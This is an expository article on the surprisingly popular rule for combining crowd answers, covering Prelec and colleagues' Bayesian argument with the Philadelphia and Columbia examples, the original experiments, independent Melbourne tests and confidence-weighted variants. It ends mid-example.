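# The surprisingly popular rule on knowledge questions: independent tests and conditions of failure

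## What is the surprisingly popular rule, and why should it work?

The surprisingly popular rule (SP) combines many people's answers to one question into a single answer. Each person answers the question and guesses how everyone else will answer. The rule picks whichever answer gets more votes than the group expected. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed it in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* because the majority can be wrong even when some voters know the right answer.

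The standard example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they remember that Philadelphia is a large, historically important city in the state and conclude that it must be the capital. The capital is Harrisburg. Any large group will probably include some people who know this, but in a majority vote the others will outvote them.

A confidence-weighted vote, which multiplies each vote by the voter's stated confidence, also fails on the Philadelphia question. When Prelec and colleagues put the question to a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the people who said yes and the people who said no were about equally confident, so the weights didn't change the result. Prelec says in Scientific American's *Hive Mind* that the important factor is how sure people are that they know something others don't, which ordinary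 confidence leaves out.

The two camps did differ in how many people they expected to agree with them. The yes voters thought nearly everyone would, while the no voters expected to be outnumbered. So the group as a whole predicted a very high yes vote. The actual yes vote was a majority but smaller than predicted, which made "no" more popular than expected.

### The rule in steps

For a question with two possible answers the procedure is short.

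1. Ask each respondent for an answer. In the MIT version people read the statement that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and marked it as more likely true or more likely false.
2. Ask each respondent for a meta-prediction, an estimate of how the others will answer. At MIT this was the percentage of other people who would mark the statement true.
3. Count the votes. This gives each answer's actual share.
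4. Average the meta-predictions of all respondents, whichever way they voted. This gives each answer's predicted share.
5. Choose the answer whose actual share is larger than its predicted share.

With two answers, the actual shares and the predicted shares each add up to 100%. If one answer gets more votes than predicted, the other must get fewer, so the rule always yields a single winner unless there is an exact tie. A majority vote selects "yes" if more than 50% of respondents choose it, whereas SP selects "yes" if more of them choose it than they predicted. If they predict that 80% will say yes and only 67% do, SP selects "no".

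The procedure uses no answer key and no record of how well anyone did on earlier questions. Much of its appeal is that it can therefore handle one-off questions, including ones that nobody will ever be able to check. Prediction markets, in which people trade contracts on future events, also let a well-informed minority override the majority, but they can't pay out until the outcome is known.

### The Philadelphia example in numbers

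Prelec and colleagues explain why an answer that is more popular than people predicted should be true with a model of two possible worlds, one where Philadelphia is the capital and one where it isn't. More people would say yes in the first world than in the second, though yes might well get a majority in both. Suppose 90% would say yes if the statement were true and 60% if it were false. People who know these two figures, but not which world they live in, will predict something between 60% and 90%. If the statement is false, 60% will say yes, which is below everyone's prediction.

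The full version of the example adds probabilities. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and the respondents are ideal reasoners who follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Before using any private knowledge, everyone gives "yes" a probability of 7/12 (the prior). Everyone also knows that 20/21 of people would vote yes if the correct answer were yes, and that 2/3 would vote yes if it were no. The correct answer is no, so 2/3 will vote for the wrong answer and 1/3 for the right one.

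Take a yes voter. Her own vote is a piece of evidence, since yes votes are commoner in the world where yes is true. By Bayes' rule her probability for "yes" becomes

(7/12 × 20/21) ÷ (7/12 × 20/21 + 5/12 × 2/3) = 2/3.

To predict how others will vote, she averages the yes vote across the two worlds, weighting each by how likely she now thinks it is: 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7. A no voter reasons the same way from the opposite evidence. He ends up 5/6 sure that the statement is false, but still predicts that most people will vote yes: 1/6 × 20/21 + 5/6 × 2/3 = 5/7.

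Two thirds of the group predict that 6/7 will vote "yes" and one third predict 5/7, so the average predicted share for "yes" is 17/21, or about 81%. The actual share is 67%. "No" therefore gets 33% of the vote, more than the predicted 19%, and SP correctly picks it.

Prelec and colleagues pair this with a second question, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. Here the prior for "yes" is only 1/3, and 2/3 of respondents would vote yes if yes were true and 1/6 if it were false.

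| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of "yes" | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Yes vote if "yes" is true | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| Yes vote if "yes" is false | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Truth | no | yes |
| Actual yes vote | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of yes voters in "yes" | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of no voters in "no" | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Yes vote predicted by yes voters | 6/7 | 1/2 |
| Yes vote predicted by no voters | 5/7 | 1/4 |
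| Predicted share for "yes" | 81% | 42% |
| Choice under SP | no | yes |

The three middle rows, which show the actual vote and the two confidences, are identical for the two questions. Only the predictions differ, yet the true answers are opposite. Any method that picks an answer from those three rows alone will pick the same one for both questions and be wrong on one of them. A majority vote picks yes for both, and so does a confidence-weighted vote, by 4/9 to 5/18. Going with the more confident camp gives no for both. Averaging everyone's probability for "yes" gives exactly one half each time, which favors neither answer.

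### Why votes and confidences are not enough

The pair illustrates a general limit. Prelec and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that no method that relies only on the votes and on the probabilities people assign to the answers can identify the right answer, even with an unlimited number of ideal respondents.

The proof constructs such pairs. It starts from any set of votes and confidences and takes any answer as the supposed truth. It then finds a prior, and a vote split for each world, with which ideal respondents would produce exactly those votes and confidences if that answer were true. The proof is always free to choose how common each kind of vote was expected to be before anyone knew which world was real. It makes this expected frequency proportional to the observed share of that vote divided by the probability its voters give to the chosen answer, and this determines the prior and the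 vote splits.

The recipe gives the two models that fit the table above, one for each possible true answer. If "yes" is true, yes votes get a weight of 2/3 ÷ 2/3 = 1 and no votes get 1/3 ÷ 1/6 = 2, so the expected split beforehand was 1/3 yes to 2/3 no, as in the Columbia model. If "no" is true, the weights are 2/3 ÷ 1/3 = 2 and 1/3 ÷ 5/6 = 2/5, so the expected split was 5/6 yes to 1/6 no, as in the Philadelphia model.

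There is a small exception, because the recipe divides by people's probabilities and so fails if somebody gives an answer zero probability. An ideal reasoner who is certain is right, so a single one would settle the question. Real people are often certain and wrong, so I doubt anyone should build a voting method on this exception.

Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2026) accept this result in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*. They start from the premise that people's own beliefs about the answer are generally not enough to reveal the truth, even with two possible answers and an infinite crowd. Respondents therefore have to provide further information, and their beliefs about one another are a natural candidate.

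### The guarantee for two answers

The classic argument for majority voting is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter has a better than even chance of being right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. On the Philadelphia question each voter has a one in three chance, so a bigger group makes the majority more reliably wrong. SP requires much less, as McCoy and Prelec (2017) explain in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*. The evidence for an answer has to be more common in the world where that answer is true than in the world where it is false, but it doesn't have to be the most common evidence in either.

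From this, Prelec and colleagues derive that when a question has two possible answers and not everyone votes correctly, ideal respondents will on average underestimate the vote for the right answer (their Theorem 2). The proof has two parts.

The right answer gets more votes in the actual world than it would have got in the other one. To see this, compare what people believe. Those who vote for the right answer give it a probability above some cut-off (one half, if people vote for whatever they think more likely) and everyone else gives it a probability below. The prior is an average of the beliefs that people might end up with, so it lies somewhere between the two groups. Hence the voters for the right answer believe in it more strongly than the prior does. Under Bayes' rule, their evidence can only have raised the probability of that answer if such evidence is more common when the answer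 is true. More exactly:

(share voting for the right answer in the actual world) ÷ (share voting for it in the other world) = (odds on it among those who vote for it) ÷ (prior odds on it).

For Philadelphia, the right answer is "no". It gets 1/3 of the vote in the actual world and 1/21 in the other, so its share is 7 times as large in the actual world. People who vote "no" put the odds that it is right at 5 to 1. The prior odds are 5 to 7, so the no voters' odds are also 7 times as large as the prior odds.

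Nobody knows which world is real, so each respondent predicts a weighted average of those two vote shares, which can't exceed the larger one. The larger one is the right answer's actual share. Anyone with any doubt predicts less than that, so the average prediction is also too low. The right answer therefore gets more votes than predicted and the wrong answer gets fewer, so SP chooses correctly.

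This reasoning does not depend on how many people are right. A third of the vote is enough, and in the ideal model a twentieth is enough too.

Schoenebeck and Tao (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, give a compact version of the proof for the simplest case, in which each person has one of two possible pieces of evidence. They show that four quantities always rise in the same order: the share voting yes if "yes" is false, the no voters' prediction of that share, the yes voters' prediction, and the share voting yes if "yes" is true. These are 2/3, 5/7, 6/7 and 20/21 for Philadelphia, and 1/6, 1/4, 1/2 and 2/3 for Columbia. The actual yes vote is the lowest of the four for Philadelphia and the highest for Columbia, so every respondent overestimates it on the first question and underestimates it on the second. With ideal respondents, one person's prediction would therefore do as well as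 the average, but averaging helps in practice because real predictions are noisy.

Theorem 2 also holds for cut-offs other than one half, provided everyone uses the same one. For example, it covers a group of doctors who all call a lesion malignant once they give it a 20% chance. The theorem does not extend directly to questions with three or more possible answers, because several answers can then be more popular than predicted. Prelec and colleagues need a more elaborate score for those questions.

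### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes an infinitely large group, so the actual vote shares exactly match the model's. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the idea to rankings and likewise guarantees success only in the limit as the crowd grows. This limitation matters more when the gap between the actual and predicted shares is small. In the Philadelphia model, the gap is 14 percentage points. In another example, from McCoy and Prelec, 80% of people would favour an answer if it were true and 70% if it were false. If the prior odds are even and the answer is false, the group would predict about 75% support and the actual share would be 70%. In a small panel, chance alone could easily close that five-point gap.

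A more demanding assumption is that everyone shares one correct model, which includes the prior and how people would vote if the answer were yes and if it were no. McCoy and Prelec concede that neither part is entirely true of real people. In their example of a diagnosis, specialists may know how common a disease is and others may not. I think the rule can still work when people are quite ignorant of these things, because it only needs the average prediction to fall on the correct side of the actual vote. But the guarantee doesn't establish when that will happen if people lack the shared model.

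Once the truth is fixed, what one respondent has learnt must also tell us nothing about what another has learnt. Chen and colleagues doubt that this holds in politics, where many people rely on the same few unreliable news sources. If a false story has just reached half the group and nobody realises how far it has spread, the false answer will be more popular than people predict, so SP will choose it. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), a paper on combining the answers of language models, raises a different worry about independence. All the language models do worse on hard questions, so their answers are correlated across a set of questions even if they are independent on each one. The paper lists the model of Prelec and colleagues among those this undermines. That seems too harsh to me, because SP takes one question at a time and needs independence only within it.

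Hardly anyone applies Bayes' rule to a trivia question, but people do seem to treat their own answer as evidence of what others think, which is the most important part of the calculation. McCoy and Prelec cite a study in which experimenters asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". About half said they would, and they predicted that 61% of the other students would too. Those who refused predicted that 30% would agree. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect, but Robyn Dawes pointed out that it need not be a mistake, since one's own reaction is good evidence about other people's. Prelec and colleagues also show that the argument still holds when people take some shortcuts, such as predicting the vote only for the world they think more likely.

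The model also assumes that respondents answer honestly. A respondent who wanted "no" to win could deliberately underpredict its share of the vote, which would lower the share it needs to win. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people in a way that rewards truthful answers, and Schoenebeck and Tao redesign the vote for settings where people care about the outcome.

Finally, the group must hold evidence that points to the truth, and some of its votes must reflect that evidence. Prelec and colleagues claim only that SP finds the best answer given what the respondents know. If what they know is misleading, that answer may be false. They suggest including this limit in the question, for instance by asking whether a given rise in global temperature is more likely than not "given current evidence". Votes can also fail to reflect the evidence. If everyone starts out 95% sure of "yes" and the best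 counter-evidence only brings people down to 70%, then everyone votes yes whether or not it is correct, everyone expects this, and neither answer is surprisingly popular. Schoenebeck and Tao avoid this problem by asking whether people have changed their minds. In their example of a department hiring a new colleague, voters can say whether meeting the candidate made them more inclined to accept. Someone who has moved from 10% to 30% can report that change, even though she would still vote to reject.

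### Correct and false reversals

SP differs from a majority vote only when the majority's answer gets fewer votes than predicted. Overturning that answer is a correct reversal if the majority was wrong, as on Philadelphia, and a false reversal if it was right. Ties aside, SP's net gain in correct answers over majority voting on a set of questions is therefore the number of correct reversals minus the number of false ones.

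False reversals never happen under the assumptions above, but they are easy to produce when those assumptions don't hold. Suppose that on the Columbia question, a third of the respondents wrongly believe that the capital of South Carolina is Charleston, and think that few people know this. They vote no and predict that 90% will vote yes. The other two thirds vote yes and predict 80%. The predicted share for "yes" is then about 83%, but the actual share is 67%, so SP wrongly picks "no". The votes and predictions look just like those on the Philadelphia question, with a confident majority and a minority that expects to lose. The assumption that fails is the shared model of the two worlds, because nobody in this group, including the people who make the Charleston mistake, has realised how common it is.

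## What did the original experiments show?

Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the surprisingly popular (SP) rule on four kinds of questions with two possible answers: state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. Overall, SP made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote. The gain was large on state capitals and small on general knowledge, and the choice of questions probably made both gains larger than they would be on an ordinary quiz.

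### The seven data sets

In the state capitals studies, three groups of students judged the same 50 statements, one for each state. The trivia study used true/false statements about history, language, science and geography. Dermatologists classified photographed skin lesions as benign or malignant, and biopsies provided the right answers. In the art studies, people sorted 90 twentieth-century works into four price bands, which Prelec and colleagues then reduced to two, above and below $30,000.

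| Data set | Respondents | Items | Right answers | Confidence ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, MIT class | 51 business students | 50 | 17 true, 33 false | no |
| Capitals, Princeton | 32 students | 50 | 17 true, 33 false | no |
| Capitals, MIT laboratory | 33 people from MIT | 50 | 17 true, 33 false | yes |
| Trivia | 39 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small paid tasks | 80 | 40 true, 40 false | yes |
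| Skin lesions | 25 dermatologists | 80 | 40 benign, 40 malignant | yes |
| Art, professionals | 20 people, mostly gallery managers | 90 | 30 high, 60 low | no |
| Art, laypeople | 20 MIT graduate students | 90 | 30 high, 60 low | no |

The dermatologists had 10.5 years of experience on average. Twelve of them saw all the benign lesions and half the malignant ones, and the other thirteen saw all the malignant lesions and half the benign ones. So 40 of the images got 25 opinions each, and the other 40 got only 12 or 13.

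The table adds up to 490 items but only 300 different questions, because three groups judged the same capitals and two groups judged the same artworks.

### Errors compared with a majority vote

Over the 490 items, SP made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote, or about 79 errors for every 100 the majority made. It made 48% fewer errors on the capitals and 14% fewer on the trivia.

McCoy told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, that 33% of the MIT students answered "no" to the Philadelphia statement and the group had predicted 23%. This ten-point gap is smaller than the 14-point gap in the idealised model.

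The trivia result rests on very few questions, since SP probably disagreed with the majority on only six of the 80 and was right on all six. Prelec and colleagues used a sign test, which looks only at the questions where one method is right and the other wrong, and calculates how likely such a lopsided split would be if the two methods were equally good. For trivia that probability, the P value, was .031, which is what a split of six to nil gives (2 × 1/2⁶). Together with the 14% reduction in errors, this suggests that the majority got about 43 questions wrong and SP about 37.

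The P value for all 490 items was far lower, below .0005, but it treats every item as a separate test. McCoy (2018) found in his doctoral thesis, *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd*, that the majority got some states wrong in all three groups. If SP corrected such an error each time, one shared misconception would count as three successes. SP also got a few states wrong in each group, but not the same states each time, so its errors on the capitals look more like chance in small groups than like misconceptions it could never overcome.

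SP did better than the other methods on the skin lesions, but Scientific American reports that the difference was not statistically significant. The magazine attributes this to the respondents all being experts, so that what they knew varied less. The small number of opinions on half of the images probably also contributed.

### Errors compared with confidence-based methods

Three of the data sets also allow a comparison with methods that use people's confidence, including the confidence-weighted vote and maximum confidence. Maximum confidence picks the answer whose voters are the most confident on average, however few they are. Prelec and colleagues report that SP made 24.2% fewer errors than the confidence-weighted vote (P = .0107) and 22.2% fewer than maximum confidence, though the latter difference was not significant (P < .13).

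They say these figures cover 290 items, but the three data sets with confidence ratings contain only 210 (50 capitals, 80 trivia statements and 80 lesions). McCoy gives 210 in his thesis, along with a smaller advantage over the confidence-weighted vote, 21.1%. The advantage over maximum confidence stays at 22.2%, with a P value of .0722, still above the usual limit of .05. The thesis is later and its count matches the data sets, so its figures are probably better.

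The confidence comparisons leave out the artworks and two of the three capitals groups, although MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds* presents them as results across all the subjects tested. For the artworks, Prelec and colleagues used a substitute for confidence, counting a vote for the lowest or highest of the four price bands twice as much as a vote for a middle band.

### Cohen's kappa

Counting right answers can be misleading when one answer is right much more often than the other. Someone who called all 90 artworks cheap would be right about 60 of them without knowing anything about art. Someone who marked every capitals statement false would get 33 out of 50. Prelec and colleagues therefore also compared the methods by Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for lucky hits:

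kappa = (A − B) ÷ (1 − B)

A is the share of questions a method gets right. B is the share it would get right on average if its answers were shuffled at random among the questions. A kappa of 1 means the method is always right, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

Two invented results for the art set show why this matters. Suppose a panel calls only three works expensive, and all three are. It is right on 63 of the 90 works, or 70%. But B is 66%, because the panel nearly always says "cheap" and most of the works are cheap, so kappa is only 0.13. A second panel calls 30 works expensive and is right about 20 of them. It is right on 70 works overall, or 78%, and B is 56%, so kappa is 0.5. The second panel has only seven more right answers, but it is much better at telling expensive works from cheap ones.

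SP had the highest kappa in all seven data sets. The Matthews correlation and the F1 score, which also account for one answer being correct more often than the other, ranked the methods similarly. Kappa adds nothing to the percentages for the trivia and the lesions, because each answer was right exactly half the time, so B is always one half. For the capitals and the art, kappa shows that SP's advantage can't be explained by a habit of giving the more common answer.

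### Why SP helped with art prices

Professionals and laypeople both put most works in the two cheaper bands. The professionals were better at telling prices apart. The chance of a high estimate was significantly related to the real price for 14 of the 20 professionals, compared with 5 of the 20 laypeople. But majority voting lost much of what the professionals knew. The average professional had a 30% chance of calling a $100,000 work expensive, while the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time.

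This can happen without anyone making a mistake. Works above $30,000 are rare, so a gallery manager who doesn't recognise a piece is sensible to guess low. But when twenty people do this, the vote counts the same background knowledge twenty times, and it outweighs whatever a few of them can see in the particular work.

People expect the low guesses, so their predictions correct for them. According to Prelec and colleagues, the surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a "high" verdict from 50% to about 25%. The average predictions they report roughly explain this threshold. Professionals who called a work expensive predicted that 53% of their colleagues would agree, while those who called it cheap predicted that 14% would say "expensive". If a share x of the panel votes "expensive", the average prediction is 0.53x + 0.14(1 − x). The actual share exceeds this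 prediction when x is above 0.14 ÷ 0.61, or 23%.

The same calculation works for the other data sets. It is approximate because it uses averages over all the questions in a set, and the predictions varied between questions.

| Verdict | Share predicted by those who voted for it | Share predicted by those who voted against it | Share needed under SP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art is expensive (professionals) | 53% | 14% | 23% |
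| Art is expensive (laypeople) | 46% | 22% | 29% |
| Capitals statement is true | 73% | 49% | 64% |
| Lesion is malignant | 79% | 34% | 62% |
| Trivia statement is true | 59% | 45% | 52% |

On the capitals, SP accepted a statement only if nearly two thirds of the group did, which makes sense if people tend to say yes to any city they have heard of. On the trivia, the threshold was close to 50%, and the predicted split was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the items, compared with 22% elsewhere. SP was therefore almost the same as a majority vote on the trivia.

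The lesion threshold suggests that dermatologists expected one another to lean towards "malignant", perhaps out of caution. SP would therefore classify some lesions as benign even though most of the doctors thought them malignant. That may reduce total errors, but a hospital would not consider a missed cancer and a false alarm equally bad, as counting errors this way assumes.

These thresholds also show that much of the evidence comes from one kind of error. The majority repeatedly undervalued art, and on the capitals it probably erred mostly by saying yes to famous cities. Anyone who already knew about these biases could have achieved much of the same improvement by adjusting the threshold by hand. SP found the direction and rough size of the correction from the respondents' own predictions, without that prior knowledge. Still, 50 statements that lead people to make the same mistake are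 weaker evidence than 50 unrelated questions would be.

### How the questions were chosen

Every capitals statement named the largest city in the state. The experimenters used all fifty states rather than selecting difficult ones, but this wording encourages a shared misconception wherever the capital is a smaller place. That was the case for 33 of the 50 statements, including those naming Birmingham, Alabama, and Milwaukee, Wisconsin. People who have to name the capital of Pennsylvania themselves may also think of Philadelphia, but they haven't been given it as a possible answer. If the statements had named a random town in each state, most people would have easily rejected the false ones, and SP would have had little to correct.

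Prelec and colleagues chose the trivia questions by how often people got them wrong. They started with 150 true/false questions from the quiz site Sporcle and ran two pilot surveys in which people only gave answers. They then paired hard questions with easy ones, for example one that 30% of people got right with one that 70% got right. The pilot majority was wrong on 39 of the final 80 questions, right on 39 and tied on two. Only 10% of people correctly rejected the claim that Japan has the world's highest life expectancy (Monaco's is higher), while 90% knew that the femur is the longest bone in the human body.

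This balance fairly tests whether SP can distinguish wrong majorities from right ones. There were as many right majorities as wrong ones, so overturning majorities at random would not have improved accuracy. But the balance also makes the 14% a poor guide to how SP would perform on an ordinary questionnaire, where majorities are usually right. Even in the simulations that Prelec and colleagues ran, the majority was right on 86% of questions.

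The weaker result on trivia is hard to explain from these experiments alone, because the trivia study used different respondents, more varied questions and a different method of selection from the capitals studies. Its Mechanical Turk workers also got a flat $5, whereas the Princeton and MIT laboratory groups could earn a bonus for accurately predicting other people's answers. The MIT class had no such bonus, so payment can't be the whole difference between students and online workers.

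How much SP reduces errors depends on how often the majority is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that SP overturns one in five wrong majorities and one in twenty right ones. On 200 questions where the majority is wrong half the time, it makes 20 correct reversals and 5 false ones, so errors fall from 100 to 85. This 15% reduction is close to the trivia result. On 200 questions where the majority is wrong only a fifth of the time, it makes 8 correct reversals and 8 false ones, so errors stay at 40.

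## Has it held up in independent tests on general-knowledge questions?

Independent researchers have compared the surprisingly popular (SP) rule with a majority vote on two new sets of true/false questions, and SP did better on both. It made 7 errors on state capitals, compared with 24 for the majority vote, and 81 on school science, compared with 114. But the same research group collected both sets, and SP's advantage varied a lot with the kind of question. Nobody seems to have published a close replication of the original capitals or trivia study that was preregistered (its methods publicly fixed before data collection).

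### The two Melbourne data sets

Wilkening, Martinie and Howe of the University of Melbourne gathered the new answers and used them in *Hidden Experts in the Crowd* (2022) to compare SP with their own modified version. For their capitals set, they put the fifty largest-city statements from 2017 to a larger group of 89 people.

The science set has 500 statements adapted from online school quizzes, 100 at each of five levels of difficulty. The easiest level covers grades 1 and 2 ("Omnivores only eat meat") and the hardest grades 11 and 12. Half the statements at every level were true. In *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020) describe collecting what is almost certainly the same set. They paid 500 American workers on Mechanical Turk a flat $4 each and dropped 41 who admitted to cheating. The other 459 each judged 100 statements, so each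 statement got about 90 opinions, compared with 39 in the 2017 trivia study. The researchers also discarded any answer that contradicted the person's own stated probability, such as a vote of "true" from someone who gave the statement a 40% chance of being true.

Respondents in both sets answered four questions about each statement:

1. Is it more likely to be true or false?
2. What percentage of the other respondents will say it is true?
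3. What is the probability that it is true?
4. What probability will the others give, on average?

SP uses only the first two answers. The modified methods described below use the last two.

The error counts come from the supplement to *Meta-Predictions Enhance Social Learning* (2025), a paper that reanalysed the Melbourne data to test another rule. That rule picks the answer whose voters better predicted the group's average probability. In the Philadelphia model, for instance, the group's average probability for "yes" is 50%. The yes voters would predict 60% and the no voters 52%, so the rule picks "no".

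| Method | Errors on 50 capitals | Errors on 500 science statements |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 24 | 114 |
| Average probability above or below 50% | 23 | 126 |
| Answer with the more confident voters | 11 | 90 |
| Minimal pivoting | 5 | 103 |
| Knowledge weighting | 3 | 98 |
| Knowledge weighting, version robust to outliers | 15 | 113 |
| SP | 7 | 81 |
| Answer with the better predictors | 2 | 79 |

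Minimal pivoting moves the average probability away from what people expected it to be, by the difference between the two. If the average is 57% and people expected 66%, the adjusted figure is 48%. Knowledge weighting is more elaborate and also uses people's predictions about one another.

SP came second on science and fourth on capitals. The people who ran this comparison were promoting a competing rule, so they had no reason to favor SP. The results for their own rule deserve more caution, though it made only two fewer errors than SP on the science statements, a negligible lead.

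### What SP changed

The majority got all 17 true capitals statements right and SP got one wrong, which is one false reversal. Of the 33 false statements, the majority got 24 wrong and SP got 6 wrong, so SP made at least 18 correct reversals. Both counts could be higher, up to 24 correct reversals and 7 false ones, because an extra correct reversal and an extra false one would cancel out in the totals. Even that split would give a P value of about .003 in a sign test, with the same caveat about similar statements as in 2017.

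Every error the majority made was to accept a large city as the capital. The majority was right only 26 times, fewer than if it had marked every statement false. SP was right 43 times, so it did much more than lean towards "false". Cohen's kappa is about 0.71 for SP and 0.20 for the majority.

On the science statements, SP was right 83.8% of the time and the majority 77.2%, so SP made 29% fewer errors. The totals by level imply that SP overturned the majority correctly at least 34 times and wrongly at least once. In the least favourable case consistent with those totals, SP would have overturned all 114 wrong majorities and 81 right ones, and a sign test would still give a P value of about .02. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for SP's lead.

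SP's lead over confidence is less certain. Picking the answer with the more confident voters led to 90 errors, only nine more than SP. If the two methods disagreed on 41 statements, for example, SP would have been right on 25 of them and wrong on 16. When two methods are equally good, a split at least that uneven happens about one time in five.

The science result eases a worry about the 2017 trivia study, which used questions chosen so that the majority would be wrong on about half. The Melbourne group chose statements by school grade, and the majority was wrong on only 23% of them. SP gained 33 right answers in all, compared with about 4 if it had corrected one in five of these wrong majorities and overturned one in twenty right ones.

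### Does the gain grow when majorities are wrong more often?

Only up to a point. The five levels of the science set show a gain that rises and then falls.

| Questions | Majority wrong | SP wrong | Correct reversals minus false ones | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, grades 1–2 | 3 of 100 | 4 | −1 | one more |
| Science, grades 3–5 | 15 of 100 | 10 | 5 | 33% fewer |
| Science, grades 6–8 | 29 of 100 | 15 | 14 | 48% fewer |
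| Science, grades 9–10 | 35 of 100 | 25 | 10 | 29% fewer |
| Science, grades 11–12 | 32 of 100 | 27 | 5 | 16% fewer |
| Capitals | 24 of 50 | 7 | 17 | 71% fewer |

SP did worse than the majority only at the easiest level, where the majority made just three errors. Its gain was largest at the middle level. At the two hardest levels, the majority made more errors, but SP corrected a smaller share of them. Each level had 100 statements, so some of these differences will be noise.

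The capitals had both the most wrong majorities and the largest gain. The original studies fit this pattern less closely. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019), which reuses the 2017 data to test other methods, reports that the majority was right on 58%, 76% and 74% of questions in the three capitals groups, 68% for the skin lesions, and 62% and 72% for the two art panels. So the majority got about 46 of the 150 capitals judgments wrong. SP made 48% fewer errors there, a net gain of about 22 correct judgments, or 15 per hundred. On the Melbourne capitals, where majorities were wrong more often, the net gain was 34 per hundred.

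The trivia questions don't fit the pattern. The same reanalysis reports that the majority was right on 61% of them, while the figures in the original paper imply about 46%, so the two analyses must have counted differently. By either count, the majority was wrong on at least 39% of the trivia questions, yet SP gained only six correct answers on 80 questions, or 7.5 per hundred. It gained nearly twice as much on the middle level of science, where the majority was wrong less often.

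A large gain from SP requires the majority to be wrong, and probably in a way that some respondents can foresee. On the capitals, many people share one tempting mistake and some of the others know about it. On a hard science statement, most people may simply be guessing. The vote then splits near the middle, as respondents expect, and there is little gap between votes and predictions for SP to detect.

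*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* also covers seven data sets from forecasting contests. The majority was right on 86% to 96% of the questions in these sets, so even a perfect method could correct only a few answers.

### Do informed people predict others better?

The reanalysis in *Meta-Predictions Enhance Social Learning* tests this more directly. For 48 of the 50 capitals statements, people who answered correctly were, on average, better at predicting the group's average probability than those who answered wrongly. Across the whole set, people whose predictions were one percentage point more accurate were 0.81 points more likely to have the right answer.

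The link was weaker on harder science questions, with corresponding figures of 0.85, 0.78, 0.64, 0.48 and 0.57 for the five levels, from easiest to hardest. One explanation in the supplement is that people who know a difficult fact find it hard to judge how many others know it. This would also help explain why SP did less well on the hardest levels.

On the 33 false capitals statements, people's confidence had no detectable relation to whether they were right, as the Philadelphia example would suggest. On science, more confident people were more often right at every level. This difference makes sense if people feel unsure about difficult science but feel certain that a famous city is the capital. So SP can add more to ordinary confidence ratings on questions with a tempting wrong answer than on questions that are merely hard.

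### A version of SP that uses confidence

SP gives each person one vote, however confident they are. A confidence-based version uses probabilities instead of votes, and its simplest form has three steps.

1. Average the probabilities that respondents give to "true".
2. Average their predictions of that average.
3. Choose "true" if the actual average is higher than the predicted one, and "false" if it is lower.

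In the Philadelphia model, the average probability for "yes" is 50% and the average prediction is 57%. The confidence-based rule picks "no", as the surprisingly popular rule does.

The advantage comes from how much each person contributes. Under SP, a no voter adds one vote for "no" and subtracts the share of "no" votes that he predicted. The ordinary no voter in the Philadelphia model is 5/6 sure of his answer and predicts that 2/7 of people will vote no, so he contributes 5/7, or 0.71. A no voter from Harrisburg who is certain of the answer knows which of the model's two worlds she is in and correctly predicts that 1/3 will vote no. She therefore contributes 2/3, or 0.67, slightly less than the ordinary no voter, even though she is better informed.

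With probabilities, the order is reversed, and the woman from Harrisburg counts for more than the ordinary no voter. She gives "yes" a probability of 0% and expects an average of 50%, a gap of 50 points. The ordinary no voter gives it 17% and expects an average of 52%, a gap of 36 points when calculated from unrounded figures.

This holds generally for ideal respondents. Suppose the group's average probability would be a if the statement were true and b if it were false. Someone who gives the statement probability p expects an average of pa + (1 − p)b. The gap between her own probability and the average she expects is therefore

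p − [pa + (1 − p)b] = p(1 − a + b) − b.

The gap measures how much someone has learnt. It is zero if her evidence hasn't moved her from the prior, because the average of all the beliefs people might end up with is the prior. It grows linearly as p moves away from the prior in either direction.

*Hidden Experts in the Crowd* argues that only its modified version of the surprisingly popular (SP) rule, not the original, should always give more weight to people with more informative evidence. In the experiments, the modified rule did weight informed people better, and people who were right more often on similar questions contributed more to the group's decision. It also beat the original on a set of 500 decision problems. So the best independent evidence for SP's basic idea also suggests that there are better ways to apply that idea than counting votes.

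### Weighting people by how far they differ from the crowd they expect

Martinie and colleagues use the same gap to produce a probability rather than a verdict. Their method, meta-probability weighting, works as follows.

1. Take each person's probability that the statement is true.
2. Take the same person's prediction of the group's average probability.
3. Find the gap between the two numbers, ignoring its sign.
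4. Divide each person's gap by the sum of all the gaps. This is that person's weight.
5. Average the probabilities using these weights.

In the Philadelphia model, the no voters' gaps are five times as large as the yes voters' gaps. There are half as many no voters, but they get 5/7 of the total weight. Weighting lowers the average for "yes" from 50% to 31%.

Martinie and colleagues then push the result towards 0% or 100%, because averages of forecasts tend to be too cautious. If p is the combined probability, the final forecast is

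pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), with a = 2.5.

This turns 31% into about 12%. It never moves a forecast across 50%, so it changes the group's stated confidence but not which answer the group favours.

An invented example shows how the modified methods can give a different answer from SP. Ten people judge one of the hardest science statements, "Sound waves and electromagnetic waves are examples of longitudinal waves", which is false because electromagnetic waves are transverse. Eight of them vaguely remember it as true, and two know some physics.

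| | The eight who say "true" | The two who say "false" | Panel average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own probability of "true" | 70% | 5% | 57% |
| Predicted share of "true" votes | 75% | 85% | 77% |
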